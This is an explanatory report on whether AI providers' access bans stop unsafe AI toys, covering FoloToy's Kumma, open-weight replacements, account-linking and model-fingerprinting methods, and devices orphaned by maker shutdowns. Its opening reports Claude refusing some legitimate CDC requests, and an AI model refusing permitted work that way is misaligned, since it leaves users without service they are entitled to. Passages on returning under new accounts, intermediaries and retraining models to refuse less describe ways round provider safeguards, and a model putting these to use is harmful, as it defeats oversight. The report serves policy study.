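Behavior that Anthropic trains into a model also stays there after deployment. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic had to work with the CDC and outside companies to fix this. A refusal learned in training works without a connection to Anthropic, so a provider can limit what an isolated model does even though it can't turn the model off.

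In this dispute, the customer ordered the removal. In early March the Department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. The Department allowed itself that long even though it had full control of its computers and had said it believed the software was dangerous.

A toy maker is unlikely to get Claude on the Pentagon's terms. It can get something similar by downloading a model, though.

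### Open-weight models and their licences

The weights of an open-weight model are the numbers set during its training. A program loads them from a file and uses them to calculate each answer. This calculation does not require contact with the company that trained the model.

Revoking an API key stops a product from getting answers through the API, but ending the licence for a downloaded model only withdraws legal permission to use the file. If the maker of a talking toy bear kept using such a model, it might be breaking the law, but the bear would talk exactly as before. To stop the maker, the model's owner would have to discover the use, identify the maker and probably sue, possibly in another country. Deleting the official download wouldn't help, since other people would already have copies.

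In some cases the owner can't end the licence either. Companies that write their own licences can include conditions on use and terminate the permission of anyone who breaks them. Others use standard open-source licences, such as Apache and MIT, which RedMonk (2026) treats as the mark of a "fully open" model. OpenAI released its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache licence in August 2025. The licence's copyright permission is irrevocable for users who follow its few conditions, none of which concerns child safety. Even if OpenAI permanently banned FoloToy from its API, FoloToy could still legally use gpt-oss in a toy bear.

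Most makers would still need someone else's computer to run the model. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes even if each parameter is stored in half a byte, so a small company would probably rent a server or pay a hosting service. The host can cut the maker off, but the maker can take the same file to another host and run the same model there, which a banned customer of a closed model can't do.

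### How good the downloadable models are

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that the best open-weight model in mid-2026, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind the closed models. The figure comes from an index by the company Artificial Analysis, on which GLM-5.2 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The gap had been almost ten months around December 2024.

Other estimates vary with the tests used. The research group Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months on its own index since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public test scores may overstate open models' abilities, and the real gap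 may be wider than three or four months.

Even ten months hardly matters for a toy. A toy bear has to understand a short question, answer in a few simple sentences and stay in character. Kumma did this well enough to sell when it ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. GLM-5.2's score matches that of GPT-5.4, which is newer than the GPT-5.1 that FoloToy was advertising in March. A maker could therefore, without anyone's permission, replace the model in the Kumma dispute with one of at least similar ability.

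The replacement might not be as safe. These indexes mostly measure skill at difficult problems, not whether a model keeps to its limits in long conversations, which Kumma failed to do. Whoever runs an open-weight model can also retrain it to refuse less, and the model comes without the monitoring a provider may do on its own servers.

### Models that run in the home or on the device

Running the model at home also removes the dependence on a hosting company. OpenToys, the do-it-yourself system described in *The Easy Way to Build Interactive AI Toys for Your Kids*, runs the model on an Apple computer. According to the OpenToys parts list, speech recognition and the toy's voice run there too, so the bear wouldn't lose speech recognition if OpenAI closed an account, as Kumma might have. The owner chooses among open models including Qwen3, Llama and Mistral, and the model doesn't change without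 the owner's knowledge. The toy and the computer have to share a Wi-Fi network, and the bear stops talking if someone closes the laptop.

Fitting the model inside the bear is harder. The chip in an OpenToys bear, an ESP32-S3, works with a few megabytes of memory. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, an open model designed for phones, has 5.1 billion parameters, according to the software firm Software Mansion. At half a byte each, they take up about 2.5 gigabytes, more than a hundred times what the toy's chip can hold. A toy with a phone's processor and memory could run the model, but would cost more and need a bigger battery.

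In December 2025, the company Tiiny AI presented a pocket-sized computer that it says runs a 120-billion-parameter model without an internet connection, according to insideHPC's *Personal ‘AI Supercomputer’ Runs 120B-Parameter LLMs On-Device, Tiiny AI Says* (2025). OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has the same number of parameters. The computer reduces computation partly by activating only some of the model's artificial neurons at each step.

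Tiiny's computer is the clearest example of a gadget that runs a large model on the device itself. No widely sold chatbot toy appears to work this way yet, and OpenToys is a hobbyist project rather than a finished product. Toys that no company can switch off are technically possible but rare for now.

The table shows what each arrangement leaves running if the model's owner bans the developer.

| Arrangement | Who can stop it | What remains after the owner's ban |
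|---|---|---|
| Closed model through a cloud platform | The platform; the owner only with the platform's help | Normal service until the platform acts |
| Closed model in an isolated system | The customer, or a contractor that runs the system for it | The installed version, but perhaps no newer one |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | The maker or the hosting company | The file, which the maker can move to another host |
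| Open-weight model on a home computer | The household | The whole toy |
| Model inside the device | The household; the maker, if the device accepts updates | The whole toy, including any faults in the model |

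## Can a provider tell whether a banned developer is still using its models?

A provider can often recognize a banned developer who returns through a new account, but only if it checks. If the developer's requests come through a cloud platform or another company's account, the provider may see nothing that links them to the developer.

OpenAI can refuse every request from a particular account, but not every request from a company such as FoloToy, because each request carries an account's key and not the name of the company that will use the answer. If a banned company uses a different account, OpenAI can't enforce the ban until someone works out that the account belongs to the same people.

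### What the provider has to go on

| What the provider receives | What it may reveal | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | A name, an email address, perhaps a company | The developer typed them in |
| Payment | The card or bank account behind the bill | A company can have several, or a supplier may pay |
| Network address | The server that sends the requests | It usually belongs to the backend, often on a rented machine |
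| Contents of requests | The hidden instructions and the conversation | The product's name appears only if the developer wrote it there |
| Volume and timing | Roughly how many people use the product, and when | Many products look alike |

An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* required customers to keep their account details accurate and barred them from buying, selling or transferring API keys. A developer who came back under a false name would have broken those terms, but OpenAI would have had to discover the false name before it could enforce them.

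The contents of requests are probably the most useful clue. A provider could find many children's products just by searching the hidden instructions for phrases such as "five-year-old". OpenAI's older terms allowed such searches, because they let it use customers' content to enforce its policies.

API requests don't include a product's serial number or show whether it is on sale, so a stuffed rabbit sold in shops can look the same to the provider as a student's weekend project.

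### How providers link one account to another

The most detailed public account of this work is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so they were already shut out, much like a banned developer.

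Anthropic connected the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, and other traces of the computers involved. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped confirm who they were.

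So a provider can sometimes trace a disguised account to a named person. But the 24,000 accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, so a lot of copying had happened by the time Anthropic published. Anthropic also describes resellers who replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

OpenAI does similar work. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, OpenAI traced the earliest activity in one campaign to the first week of July. By November it was closing thousands of linked accounts in a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the Chinese outlet 新智元's summary of a later OpenAI report.

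A toy maker would be harder to detect than a company copying a model because its requests would look normal. By contrast, Anthropic noticed variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Every toy repeats its hidden instructions too, but so does every other chatbot product, and children ask about many different subjects. The toy maker's traffic could still be large. If 500 bears each sent 40 questions a day, they would send 20,000 requests daily and pass the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek in about eight days.

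The provider therefore has to compare new accounts with the banned developer's old requests. If FoloToy had copied its instructions word for word into a second account, the match should have been easy to find. But FoloToy says it added new safety rules in November 2025. Rewriting instructions in response to critics also makes a company harder to recognize, whatever its motive.

False matches are the other difficulty. Suppose a provider has a million developer accounts and compares each of them with a banned one. If the comparison wrongly matches one innocent account in a thousand, it flags about 1,000 innocent developers. A second signal with the same error rate would cut that to about one, but only if the two signals were independent:

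1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

Real signals often aren't independent. FoloToy publishes its software and sample characters, so unaffiliated hobbyists may use the same instructions and rent servers from the same hosts.

A wrong match can harm a legitimate developer. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) describes a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" and restored 11 days later with an apology. The same mistake with a toy maker's account could silence all its toys for just as long.

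### PIRG's sign-up test

This matching can happen only after a developer opens an account. For their March 2026 report *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich of PIRG tested how much information the providers ask for at sign-up.

PIRG's testers approached five companies. Landymore reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic information, such as an email address and a card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

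The three platforms were Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News story. So Anthropic hosted a simulated children's toy even though it was the one company that asked about children. Neither article reports how PIRG answered Anthropic's question, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic ignored a truthful answer or never got one.

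Anthropic requires organizations to agree to extra conditions before they offer a Claude product to under-18s, but NBC also found that developers who signed up as an "individual" never saw those conditions. A one-person toy business could sign up that way in good faith and miss them, although it arguably counts as an organization.

Anthropic told NBC that it requires developers to use age-appropriate safeguards and tell people that they are talking to an AI. OpenAI pointed to its classifiers and its enforcement against developers. Google and xAI didn't reply. Google bars developers from using its models in services aimed at under-18s, but PIRG found five toys that claimed to use its models.

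Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for kids. OpenAI once collected something close to this. Until November 9, 2022, it required developers to register their applications, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026). It then dropped the requirement and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods.

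Registration wouldn't stop a developer who was willing to lie, but it would give the provider a product name to compare with the one on the box. OpenAI seems to have lacked such a name in the cases that followed.

PIRG's test shows that the companies ask new applicants for little information. It is weak evidence that FoloToy could have signed up again as easily, because PIRG had never been banned. A provider can compare a new card or network address with those of banned customers without asking the applicant anything, so the test doesn't show whether OpenAI would have noticed FoloToy coming back.

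### The bunny with ChatGPT on its box

PIRG found more than 20 toys for sale online that were advertised as using OpenAI's models. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, and some claimed their toys used both OpenAI and Google. Naming a famous model helps sell a toy, so a label is poor evidence of which model the toy uses.

The Alilo Smart AI Bunny shows how hard it is to check a product's claim to use a particular model, even for the model's provider. Alilo, based in Shenzhen, advertised the bunny as using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. *AI toys for kids* (2025) quotes NBC's December 2025 reporting that the packaging and manual named ChatGPT. OpenAI told NBC that Alilo was not a customer.

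In *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025), OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's internet domain. It said it was investigating whether Alilo was sending traffic through OpenAI's API. Alilo didn't respond to Harding's questions.

OpenAI didn't explain how it searched for the domain. It may have looked for accounts with an Alilo email address, or for requests from servers registered to Alilo. Either search would find a company that signed up openly but miss most other arrangements.

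| How the bunny might get its answers | Would a search for Alilo's domain find it? |
|---|---|
| Alilo's own account, opened with a company email address | Probably |
| An account that an employee opened with a personal address | Probably not |
| The account of a supplier that runs the toy's backend | No |
| A cloud platform that sells OpenAI's models | No |
| Another company's model, with a false or outdated label | No, because there is nothing to find |

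OpenAI's search found nothing, and that result is therefore about equally consistent with each of the last four rows. Two of those cases could arise without anyone trying to hide. For example, a toy company may buy a finished talking module from an electronics supplier and know little about the accounts it uses.

The bunny isn't the only toy with this problem. OpenAI told NBC that Curio, whose fine print names OpenAI, wasn't a customer either.

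OpenAI could have run a better check by buying one of the toy bunnies. An employee could say an unusual sentence to it, then search OpenAI's traffic from that minute for the same words. A match would identify the account, even if it was under someone else's name. Speech recognition might get a word or two wrong, so the employee would repeat the test with several sentences.

If several attempts turned up no match, OpenAI could be fairly confident that the bunny wasn't using its API directly. It would then have to ask Microsoft and any other platform that sells its models to run the same search. The method only works if OpenAI can search recent requests, and some customers may have arrangements that limit what OpenAI stores.

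OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the result of its investigation or said whether it tried anything like this with the bunny or Kumma. A match in Kumma's case would have shown whether FoloToy was telling the truth about GPT-5.

### How outsiders try to identify a model

People outside the provider can't search its traffic, so they have to infer which model a toy uses from its answers. Asking the toy directly is unreliable, because its hidden instructions may give it a false identity and models sometimes get their own names wrong.

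A better method identifies a model by its habits of wording. Researchers put the same questions to several known models and train a program to tell the answers apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a program that picked the right source 97.1% of the time when choosing among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese designed *LLMmap* (2025) to identify the model inside a finished application. It sends a few questions chosen to draw out differences between models, and it identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy from as few as eight exchanges. They designed it to work even when the model has instructions that the tester can't see, as it does in a toy.

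Those figures would probably be lower for a teddy bear. It answers in a couple of short sentences, so each reply contains less evidence of which model produced it. The replies are also spoken, so the tester can't use the punctuation and layout that help distinguish written answers. The maker's filter may replace some answers with stock phrases, and the backend may use different models for different questions.

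A program of this kind can also identify only the models it has learned. If a toy runs on an unfamiliar model, the program may pick the nearest one it knows unless its designers have included a "none of these" option. New versions come out every few months, so the collection of known answers needs constant updating.

Even a perfect result would identify only the model, not the account used to access it. If a test had shown in March 2026 that Kumma ran on GPT-5.1, it would have ruled out a false claim by FoloToy about which model it used. But it couldn't have shown whether FoloToy accessed the model through a second account or an intermediary. Only OpenAI or the intermediary has the records to determine that.

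### Identity checks and user codes

A provider can make a second account harder to open by asking for proof of identity. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's help centre lists failure to complete a required identity check as a possible reason for closing an account, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026).

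An identity check makes it harder for a banned developer to return, because the developer needs another person or company to register the account. The check is less effective against a business with many employees, and it doesn't stop a business that buys access through a supplier who passes the check honestly. The provider also has to compare the new identity with its list of banned customers, including the owners of banned companies.

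OpenAI asks developers to attach end-user codes to requests. These codes aren't meant to identify the developer, and they don't prove who the developer is, because the developer creates them. They could still expose a banned developer who opens a new account and neglects to change them, since software that generates the same code for the same toy would send the old codes from the new account.

Reports of a large wave of account closures in November 2026 remain unverified. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected complaints from November 7, most from people who said they had received no email beforehand. 每经网 reported that OpenAI's support account told users how to appeal but gave no reason for the closures, and that the company had not published an announcement or a total.

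One of several theories from users was that the closures followed a limit, introduced around November 2, on how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. 机器之心 lists the affected plans as Go, Plus and Pro, which are ChatGPT subscriptions. A toy's backend uses the API, so the limit wouldn't necessarily hinder a banned toy maker.

### The approval rule for intermediaries

On October 21, 2026, OpenAI announced a rule for resellers. Since November 20, any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models has first needed the company's review and approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives model routers and AI gateways, such as Netlify's, as examples.

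Approved intermediaries must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and enforce their rules consistently across their services. Because an intermediary knows its own customers, it could identify a banned developer that account matching can't, if OpenAI gave it the developer's name. The published policy doesn't specify whether OpenAI will share such names, and without them an intermediary might approve FoloToy without knowing about the ban.

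The rule exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features. Kumma is such an application, so its maker wouldn't need approval to put an OpenAI model in a teddy bear, although OpenAI's other policies would still apply. The exemption makes sense for most developers, who have no reason to wait for a review before adding a chatbot to a shopping site. It also means the rule doesn't restore the product register that OpenAI gave up in 2022.

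Suppliers that run the talking part of other companies' toys are harder to classify. A supplier looks like an intermediary if it lets each toy brand write its own instructions and choose a model. But one that sells a finished voice the brand can't change can argue that it is an application, and OpenAI may never learn which toys contain it. If Alilo bought its bunny's voice that way, OpenAI might know no more about the bunny under the new rule than it did in December 2025.

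## How long do AI devices work after their maker stops supporting them?

Most AI devices stop answering as soon as their maker turns off its servers. The AI model may still be available, but the device needs those servers to send it the owner's questions. In the two best-documented closures, both in the winter of 2024–25, one maker gave ten days' notice and the other ended up giving about seven weeks. One of the devices later worked again, first with server software that owners could run at home and then through a paid service from a new company.

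There seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 of a maker shutting down the servers behind an AI toy or wearable, so these two are still the best guide.

### The Humane AI Pin

Humane's AI Pin was a small square device that people attached to their clothes. It had a camera, a microphone and a laser projector that displayed information on the wearer's hand. It answered spoken questions through Humane's servers. It went on sale in April 2024 for $700, plus a mandatory fee of $24 a month. By December the starting price was $499, according to Humane.

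Humane announced on February 18, 2025, that it had stopped selling the Ai Pin, according to MacRumors' *Humane's $700 Ai Pin Discontinued and Defunct After Less Than 1 Year* (2025). Nolan (2025) covered the deal behind the closure in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*. In instructions reprinted by Gruber (2025), Humane told customers that the pins would lose their connection to its servers at noon Pacific time on February 28, and that it would permanently delete their data then.

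After that, the pin could still show its battery level, but it could no longer answer questions, make calls, send texts or use mobile data. Humane recommended recycling it.

Humane refunded only pins that shipped on or after November 15, 2024, and customers had to claim by February 27. A customer whose pin shipped on November 14 got three and a half months of service and no refund for the device. A customer who bought the pin at launch had paid about $940 before tax, including ten monthly payments. Humane refunded the unused part of the monthly plan, according to TechSpot.

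The pin came with a one-year warranty, so even the first buyers were still covered when the servers closed. The warranty was little help because the hardware hadn't failed. Hackaday's *Flopped Humane “AI Pin” Gets An Experimental SDK* (2025) notes that the devices technically still work but "can't do much of anything".

### Moxie, the children's robot

Embodied made Moxie, a talking robot for children aged roughly 5 to 10. In 2022 it cost $1,000 plus a recurring $39 fee (Fortune, 2022). By December 2024 the price had fallen to $799. That month, Embodied told customers it was closing, as Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported on December 10.

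Embodied explained in its *Closing FAQs* that its lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. It expected its Moxie robots to stop working "within days" and said it couldn't afford refunds. If someone bought the company or its assets, Embodied would try to prioritize people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, some of them as a holiday gift. It also gave parents a letter to help explain the closure to their children.

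Embodied had advertised its Moxie robot's "GPT-powered AI", so Moxie probably relied on OpenAI's models. The robots were going to stop working because Embodied could no longer pay for the service that connected them. OpenAI hadn't banned Embodied and was still selling its models.

Embodied told owners in the same notice that nobody could reproduce its cloud services locally. But within two weeks, on December 20, it announced OpenMoxie, a program that would perform many of the servers' functions on a computer in the owner's home, as AppleInsider reported. *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, a thread on an owners' forum, gives the release date as January 17, 2025. Embodied said in its *OpenMoxie Release* that its own servers would shut down by January 30.

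Owners therefore had up to seven weeks instead of a few days. In that time, they had to install a software update from Embodied so that their robot could connect to a home computer, and the download could take an hour. Any Moxie left switched off that winter would have missed the update.

### Running a robot without its maker

To replace a maker's servers, owners need software that does the servers' work and a device that will connect to it. Embodied provided both before it closed. Humane gave its customers neither, and the pin's software was locked. Volunteers have since built PenumbraOS, which lets outside programs use protected functions on the pin, but it is not a replacement service that an ordinary customer could switch on. Hackaday describes it as an experimental platform for developers.

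OpenMoxie also takes some effort to set up. According to DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a public copy of the project, an owner needs a computer on the same wireless network as the robot, the program Docker and an OpenAI account with credit on it. The owner enters a few commands and then changes the robot's settings on a web page. Daily missions, reading and a workout activity still work, but the parent app and several newer activities are missing. Parents can remove activities their child dislikes and write their own simple conversations.

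Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* argues that many owners may have missed the update or found the setup too difficult. Nobody seems to have published how many Moxies were updated and set up.

Like the Cursor customers who used their own keys, these families would be unaffected by a ban on the product's developer. But OpenAI's routine model retirements could still affect them, because the project uses OpenAI's Whisper for speech recognition. If a family's copy still requests whisper-1 when OpenAI retires it in February 2027, the robot will stop recognizing speech unless someone changes the software, and Embodied promised no updates.

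Embodied also declined to promise that OpenMoxie meets any consumer protection rules. A robot revived with OpenMoxie has no company watching for bad answers or fixing them, which matters more for a toy than for most devices.

Moxie Robots, Inc., founded in 2025 according to its *About Us* page, later bought the rights to the Moxie robot and started a new service. By March 2026 it was gradually reactivating old robots for $39 a month, or $348 a year. About 5% of them may not qualify because they missed an update in 2022. A family without OpenMoxie or an early place on the waiting list could have had a silent robot for a year or more.

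Reactivated robots have no memory of the child. Moxie Robots says it received none of Embodied's customer data, so every family starts again as a new customer. It says it also received none of the money families had already paid Embodied.

### What every conversation costs the maker

An ordinary teddy bear costs its maker nothing after the sale. An AI bear costs its maker a little every time a child talks to it, because the maker pays for speech recognition, the model and usually the voice. If the customer pays only once, the profit on the sale has to cover all of this:

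months of service funded = margin per device ÷ monthly running cost

Suppose a $99 toy leaves its maker with $30 after parts, assembly, shipping and the shop's share. The prices below are round numbers chosen for illustration, since actual prices differ between models and change often. One short exchange might cost:

- $0.0005 to recognize five seconds of speech, at $0.006 a minute.
- $0.0008 for the model to read 1,600 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation, at $0.50 per million.
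- $0.0002 for it to write a 40-token answer, at $5 per million.
- $0.0025 to speak the answer for ten seconds, at $0.015 a minute.

Each exchange costs $0.004 in total. At 40 exchanges a day, the toy costs $4.80 a month to run, so the $30 covers just over six months. A toy bought at Christmas would start losing money for its maker around the end of June.

The result depends heavily on how much the child uses the toy. This table also shows the effect of a $4.99 monthly subscription, ignoring payment fees.

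| Exchanges a day | Monthly running cost | How long $30 lasts without a subscription | With $4.99 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.20 | 25 months | The maker gains $3.79 a month |
| 40 | $4.80 | 6 months | The maker gains $0.19 a month |
| 100 | $12.00 | 2.5 months | The maker loses $7.01 a month, so $30 lasts about 4 months |

Without a subscription, the children who use the toy most cost the maker the most money. A maker can reduce that cost by using cheaper services. In this example, the voice accounts for more than half the cost of each exchange. FoloToy's default settings use a free voice service, which would reduce the cost in the middle row to $1.80 a month and make the $30 last almost 17 months. The maker could also choose a cheaper model or send it less of the earlier conversation, but either change could alter how the toy behaves.

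A subscription helps only if owners pay for it. If half the owners in the middle row subscribed and the maker kept serving the rest for free, the $30 per toy would last 13 months. The maker can also switch off features for owners who don't pay. In *SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review*, Davis (2026) tested a $700 robot pet that works this way and called it "utterly ruined by subscription-locked features". The maker was still in business, and some of the AI features ran on the pet itself.

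The formula estimates when a toy starts to lose money, but its maker may close later or sooner than that. A growing company can cover the losses on old toys with the profit on new ones, and investors may cover losses for years. A company may also close sooner, because the running costs here leave out staff, customer support and the backend. Humane and Embodied both charged monthly fees far higher than $4.99, and both closed anyway. Embodied told customers in its *Moxie Subscription Plan* that the fee covered their unlimited use of its cloud services, but a fee could do that and still leave the company dependent on its next investor.

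A maker that relies on new sales is in trouble if shops drop its products. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Amazon removed most child-targeted AI toys from its site around the start of December 2026. The removal didn't disconnect any toy already sold, but it cut off some of the income that makers could have used to keep those toys running.

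### What buyers are told about support

Companies tend to describe the friendship an AI companion offers in more detail than the service it runs on. *AI Toys Are a Nightmare Before Christmas* (Wright, 2026) reports that Alilo's website calls its bunny "an AI friend that comforts, teaches, and inspires". Embodied's *Moxie Rental* offered renters a "lifetime family membership" at $149 a month, but the company's terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice.

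Some families buy these products for more than entertainment, and for them the length of support is part of what they are paying for. Embodied presented Moxie as a complement to traditional therapy. In *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?*, Lucas Rowlands (2026) recommends an *MIT Technology Review* article by Sara Harrison about companion toys for neurodivergent children and whether such products can last.

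Buyers of other connected products also get little information about how long support will last. In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of 184 such products. For nearly 89% of them, the staff couldn't find on the product's web page how long the maker would provide software updates. The study covered connected devices in general, so it doesn't show whether makers of AI toys disclose this more or less often.

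US law doesn't set a clear minimum support period, according to Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?*. The FTC took no formal action in an earlier case over a device that had been on sale as recently as 18 months before, partly because the company gave customers full refunds. Humane refused refunds to most of its customers. Consumer Reports also asks whether a company that buys another's assets, as HP bought Humane's, takes on any duty to the seller's customers.

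Since April 2024, British law has required makers of connected products to state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted the same year, requires makers to tell buyers when security support will end, and normally to provide it for at least five years. At adoption, most of the Act's requirements were due to apply from December 2027.

These laws concern fixes for security flaws, so a maker could promise five years of security updates without promising to keep the conversation service open that long. A bankrupt maker may be unable to provide either the updates or the service.

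### A closed maker and a banned maker

A maker's closure usually does more to silence a device than a provider's ban.

| What happens | Does the backend keep running? | What it takes for the device to talk again |
|---|---|---|
| The provider bans the maker | Yes | The maker connects another model |
| The maker closes | No | Someone supplies a new backend, and the device accepts it |
| The owner stops paying a subscription | Yes | The owner pays, or the maker restores free access |
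| A shop stops selling the device | Yes | Nothing, because it never stopped |

FoloToy still had its server after the ban and may have been advertising a replacement chatbot within six days. Embodied's engineers took more than five weeks from the closure announcement to release OpenMoxie, even though they knew the robot thoroughly and could still update it. Once a maker shuts down its backend, a valid API key makes no difference because no server is left to use it.

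A ban can still lead a maker to close. A small maker that can't find another model, or that loses its Christmas sales while looking for one, may run out of money and turn off its servers. Its customers' devices would then stop working because of the ban, though weeks or months after it. None of the bans described above is known to have ended this way.

FoloToy's server software is already public, whereas Embodied released OpenMoxie only when it was closing. If owners can enter a new server address on a Kumma, a technically confident parent could keep the toy talking even after FoloToy had closed.

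## How well does an access ban work as a safety measure?

An access ban can interrupt an unsafe product faster than any court or regulator, but a ban alone rarely ends the product. How much harm it prevents depends mostly on which model the developer connects next and how the product behaves afterwards.

### The case for bans

Speed is the best argument for access bans. OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy one day after PIRG published its tests of Kumma. Similar findings about AI toys also led to California's law against them, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. But that law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, more than 13 months after PIRG's first report.

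A provider can also revoke access without anyone's permission. OpenAI only had to decide that FoloToy had broken its terms. It didn't have to prove that a child had been harmed or win a case against a company in another country.

A ban can also affect every unit at once, including those already sold, whereas stopping sales of a toy bear leaves the ones in children's homes working. When a provider refuses the maker's API requests, a bear bought six months ago loses its model at the same time as one still in the warehouse, and parents don't have to read a notice or return the toy.

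Bans also put pressure on developers. FoloToy had promised to withdraw only Kumma, but had stopped selling all its toys by the day OpenAI confirmed the suspension. Delphi took down Dean.Bot even though the bot was already running on a different model. But Jason Rohrer gave up GPT-3 rather than accept OpenAI's conditions for Project December.

There is little evidence that Kumma's ban pushed other toy makers to make safer products. A year later, the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny failed PIRG's tests much as Kumma had. OpenAI had said Alilo wasn't its customer, so the threat of losing an OpenAI account may have meant little to Alilo.

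### The case against bans, and the replies

The strongest objection to access bans is that developers switch providers. A provider that bans a toy maker loses its influence over the toy, and the maker may choose a model with weaker safeguards. The provider still has a good reason to stop supplying a product it considers dangerous, whatever its competitors do, but stopping doesn't make children any safer if the maker switches. A better defense of bans as a safety measure is that some developers won't switch, and others will fix the product while they look for a new supplier.

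Outsiders also find it hard to verify a ban, and public records can mislead them. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, records FoloToy's sales pause and safety review, but its AI-generated summary mentions neither OpenAI's ban nor the bear's return to sale. A parent who looked up Kumma there could reasonably conclude that it had left the market.

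Lawmakers also had incomplete information. In a March 2026 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the maker of one plush bear had suspended sales and taken steps to fix the problems. They didn't mention that the bear was back on sale or that its model provider had banned the maker. Providers could mostly fix this by publishing which products they have cut off and answering questions about them. OpenAI has so far given short answers about one account.

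Owners may never hear about a ban. FoloToy was OpenAI's customer, but OpenAI had no list of the families who had bought a bear. A provider can't notify owners alone, so that duty should probably fall on companies that know the buyers.

An access ban also takes the service away from people who were using it harmlessly. A family that used Kumma only for short bedtime stories might never have heard the answers that PIRG's testers did, but would have lost the bear too. For a $99 toy, the loss is small compared with the possible harm, and most parents would accept it. The decision would be harder for a product like Moxie, which some families bought to support a child's therapy.

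A provider can reduce this drawback by restricting the product before cutting it off. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, sets out the early case for this. It describes how AI companies should respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, with options ranging from restricting particular users, features or uses to shutting down the model. The paper mainly addresses catastrophic risks, but the approach also suits toys. Kumma's answers got worse in long conversations, so OpenAI could in principle have limited how much earlier conversation each request could contain.

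O'Brien, Ee and Williams also advise companies to keep control over access to their models and to warn downstream users that they may take such steps. They exclude open-source models, because the company that released one can do little to enforce restrictions on it.

Bans also have the greatest effect on developers who sign up openly. FoloToy had an account that OpenAI could find and close within a day. If Alilo's bunny gets its answers through a supplier's account, Alilo has no account of its own for OpenAI to close. If providers ban whoever is easiest to identify, toy makers could learn to get access through intermediaries instead. Providers can counter this by requiring their suppliers and resellers to name the products they serve. OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries appears to require less than that.

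### How much harm remains after a switch

A simple calculation shows why the replacement matters so much. Suppose providers ban a group of equally harmful products. Call the share that switch to another model *s*. Call the harm that a product causes after switching, compared with before, *r*. If *r* is 0.5, the product causes half as much harm as it used to. Products that don't switch cause none. Then:

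harm remaining = s × r

Suppose 80% of the banned products switch, so *s* is 0.8. The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate.

| Harm after switching, compared with before (r) | Calculation | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much (0.5) | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| The same (1) | 0.8 × 1 | 80% |
| Half as much again (1.5) | 0.8 × 1.5 | 120% |

In the last row, the bans make things worse even though a fifth of the products are gone. With *s* at 0.8, this happens whenever *r* is above 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). If every product switched, any increase in harm from switching would have this effect.

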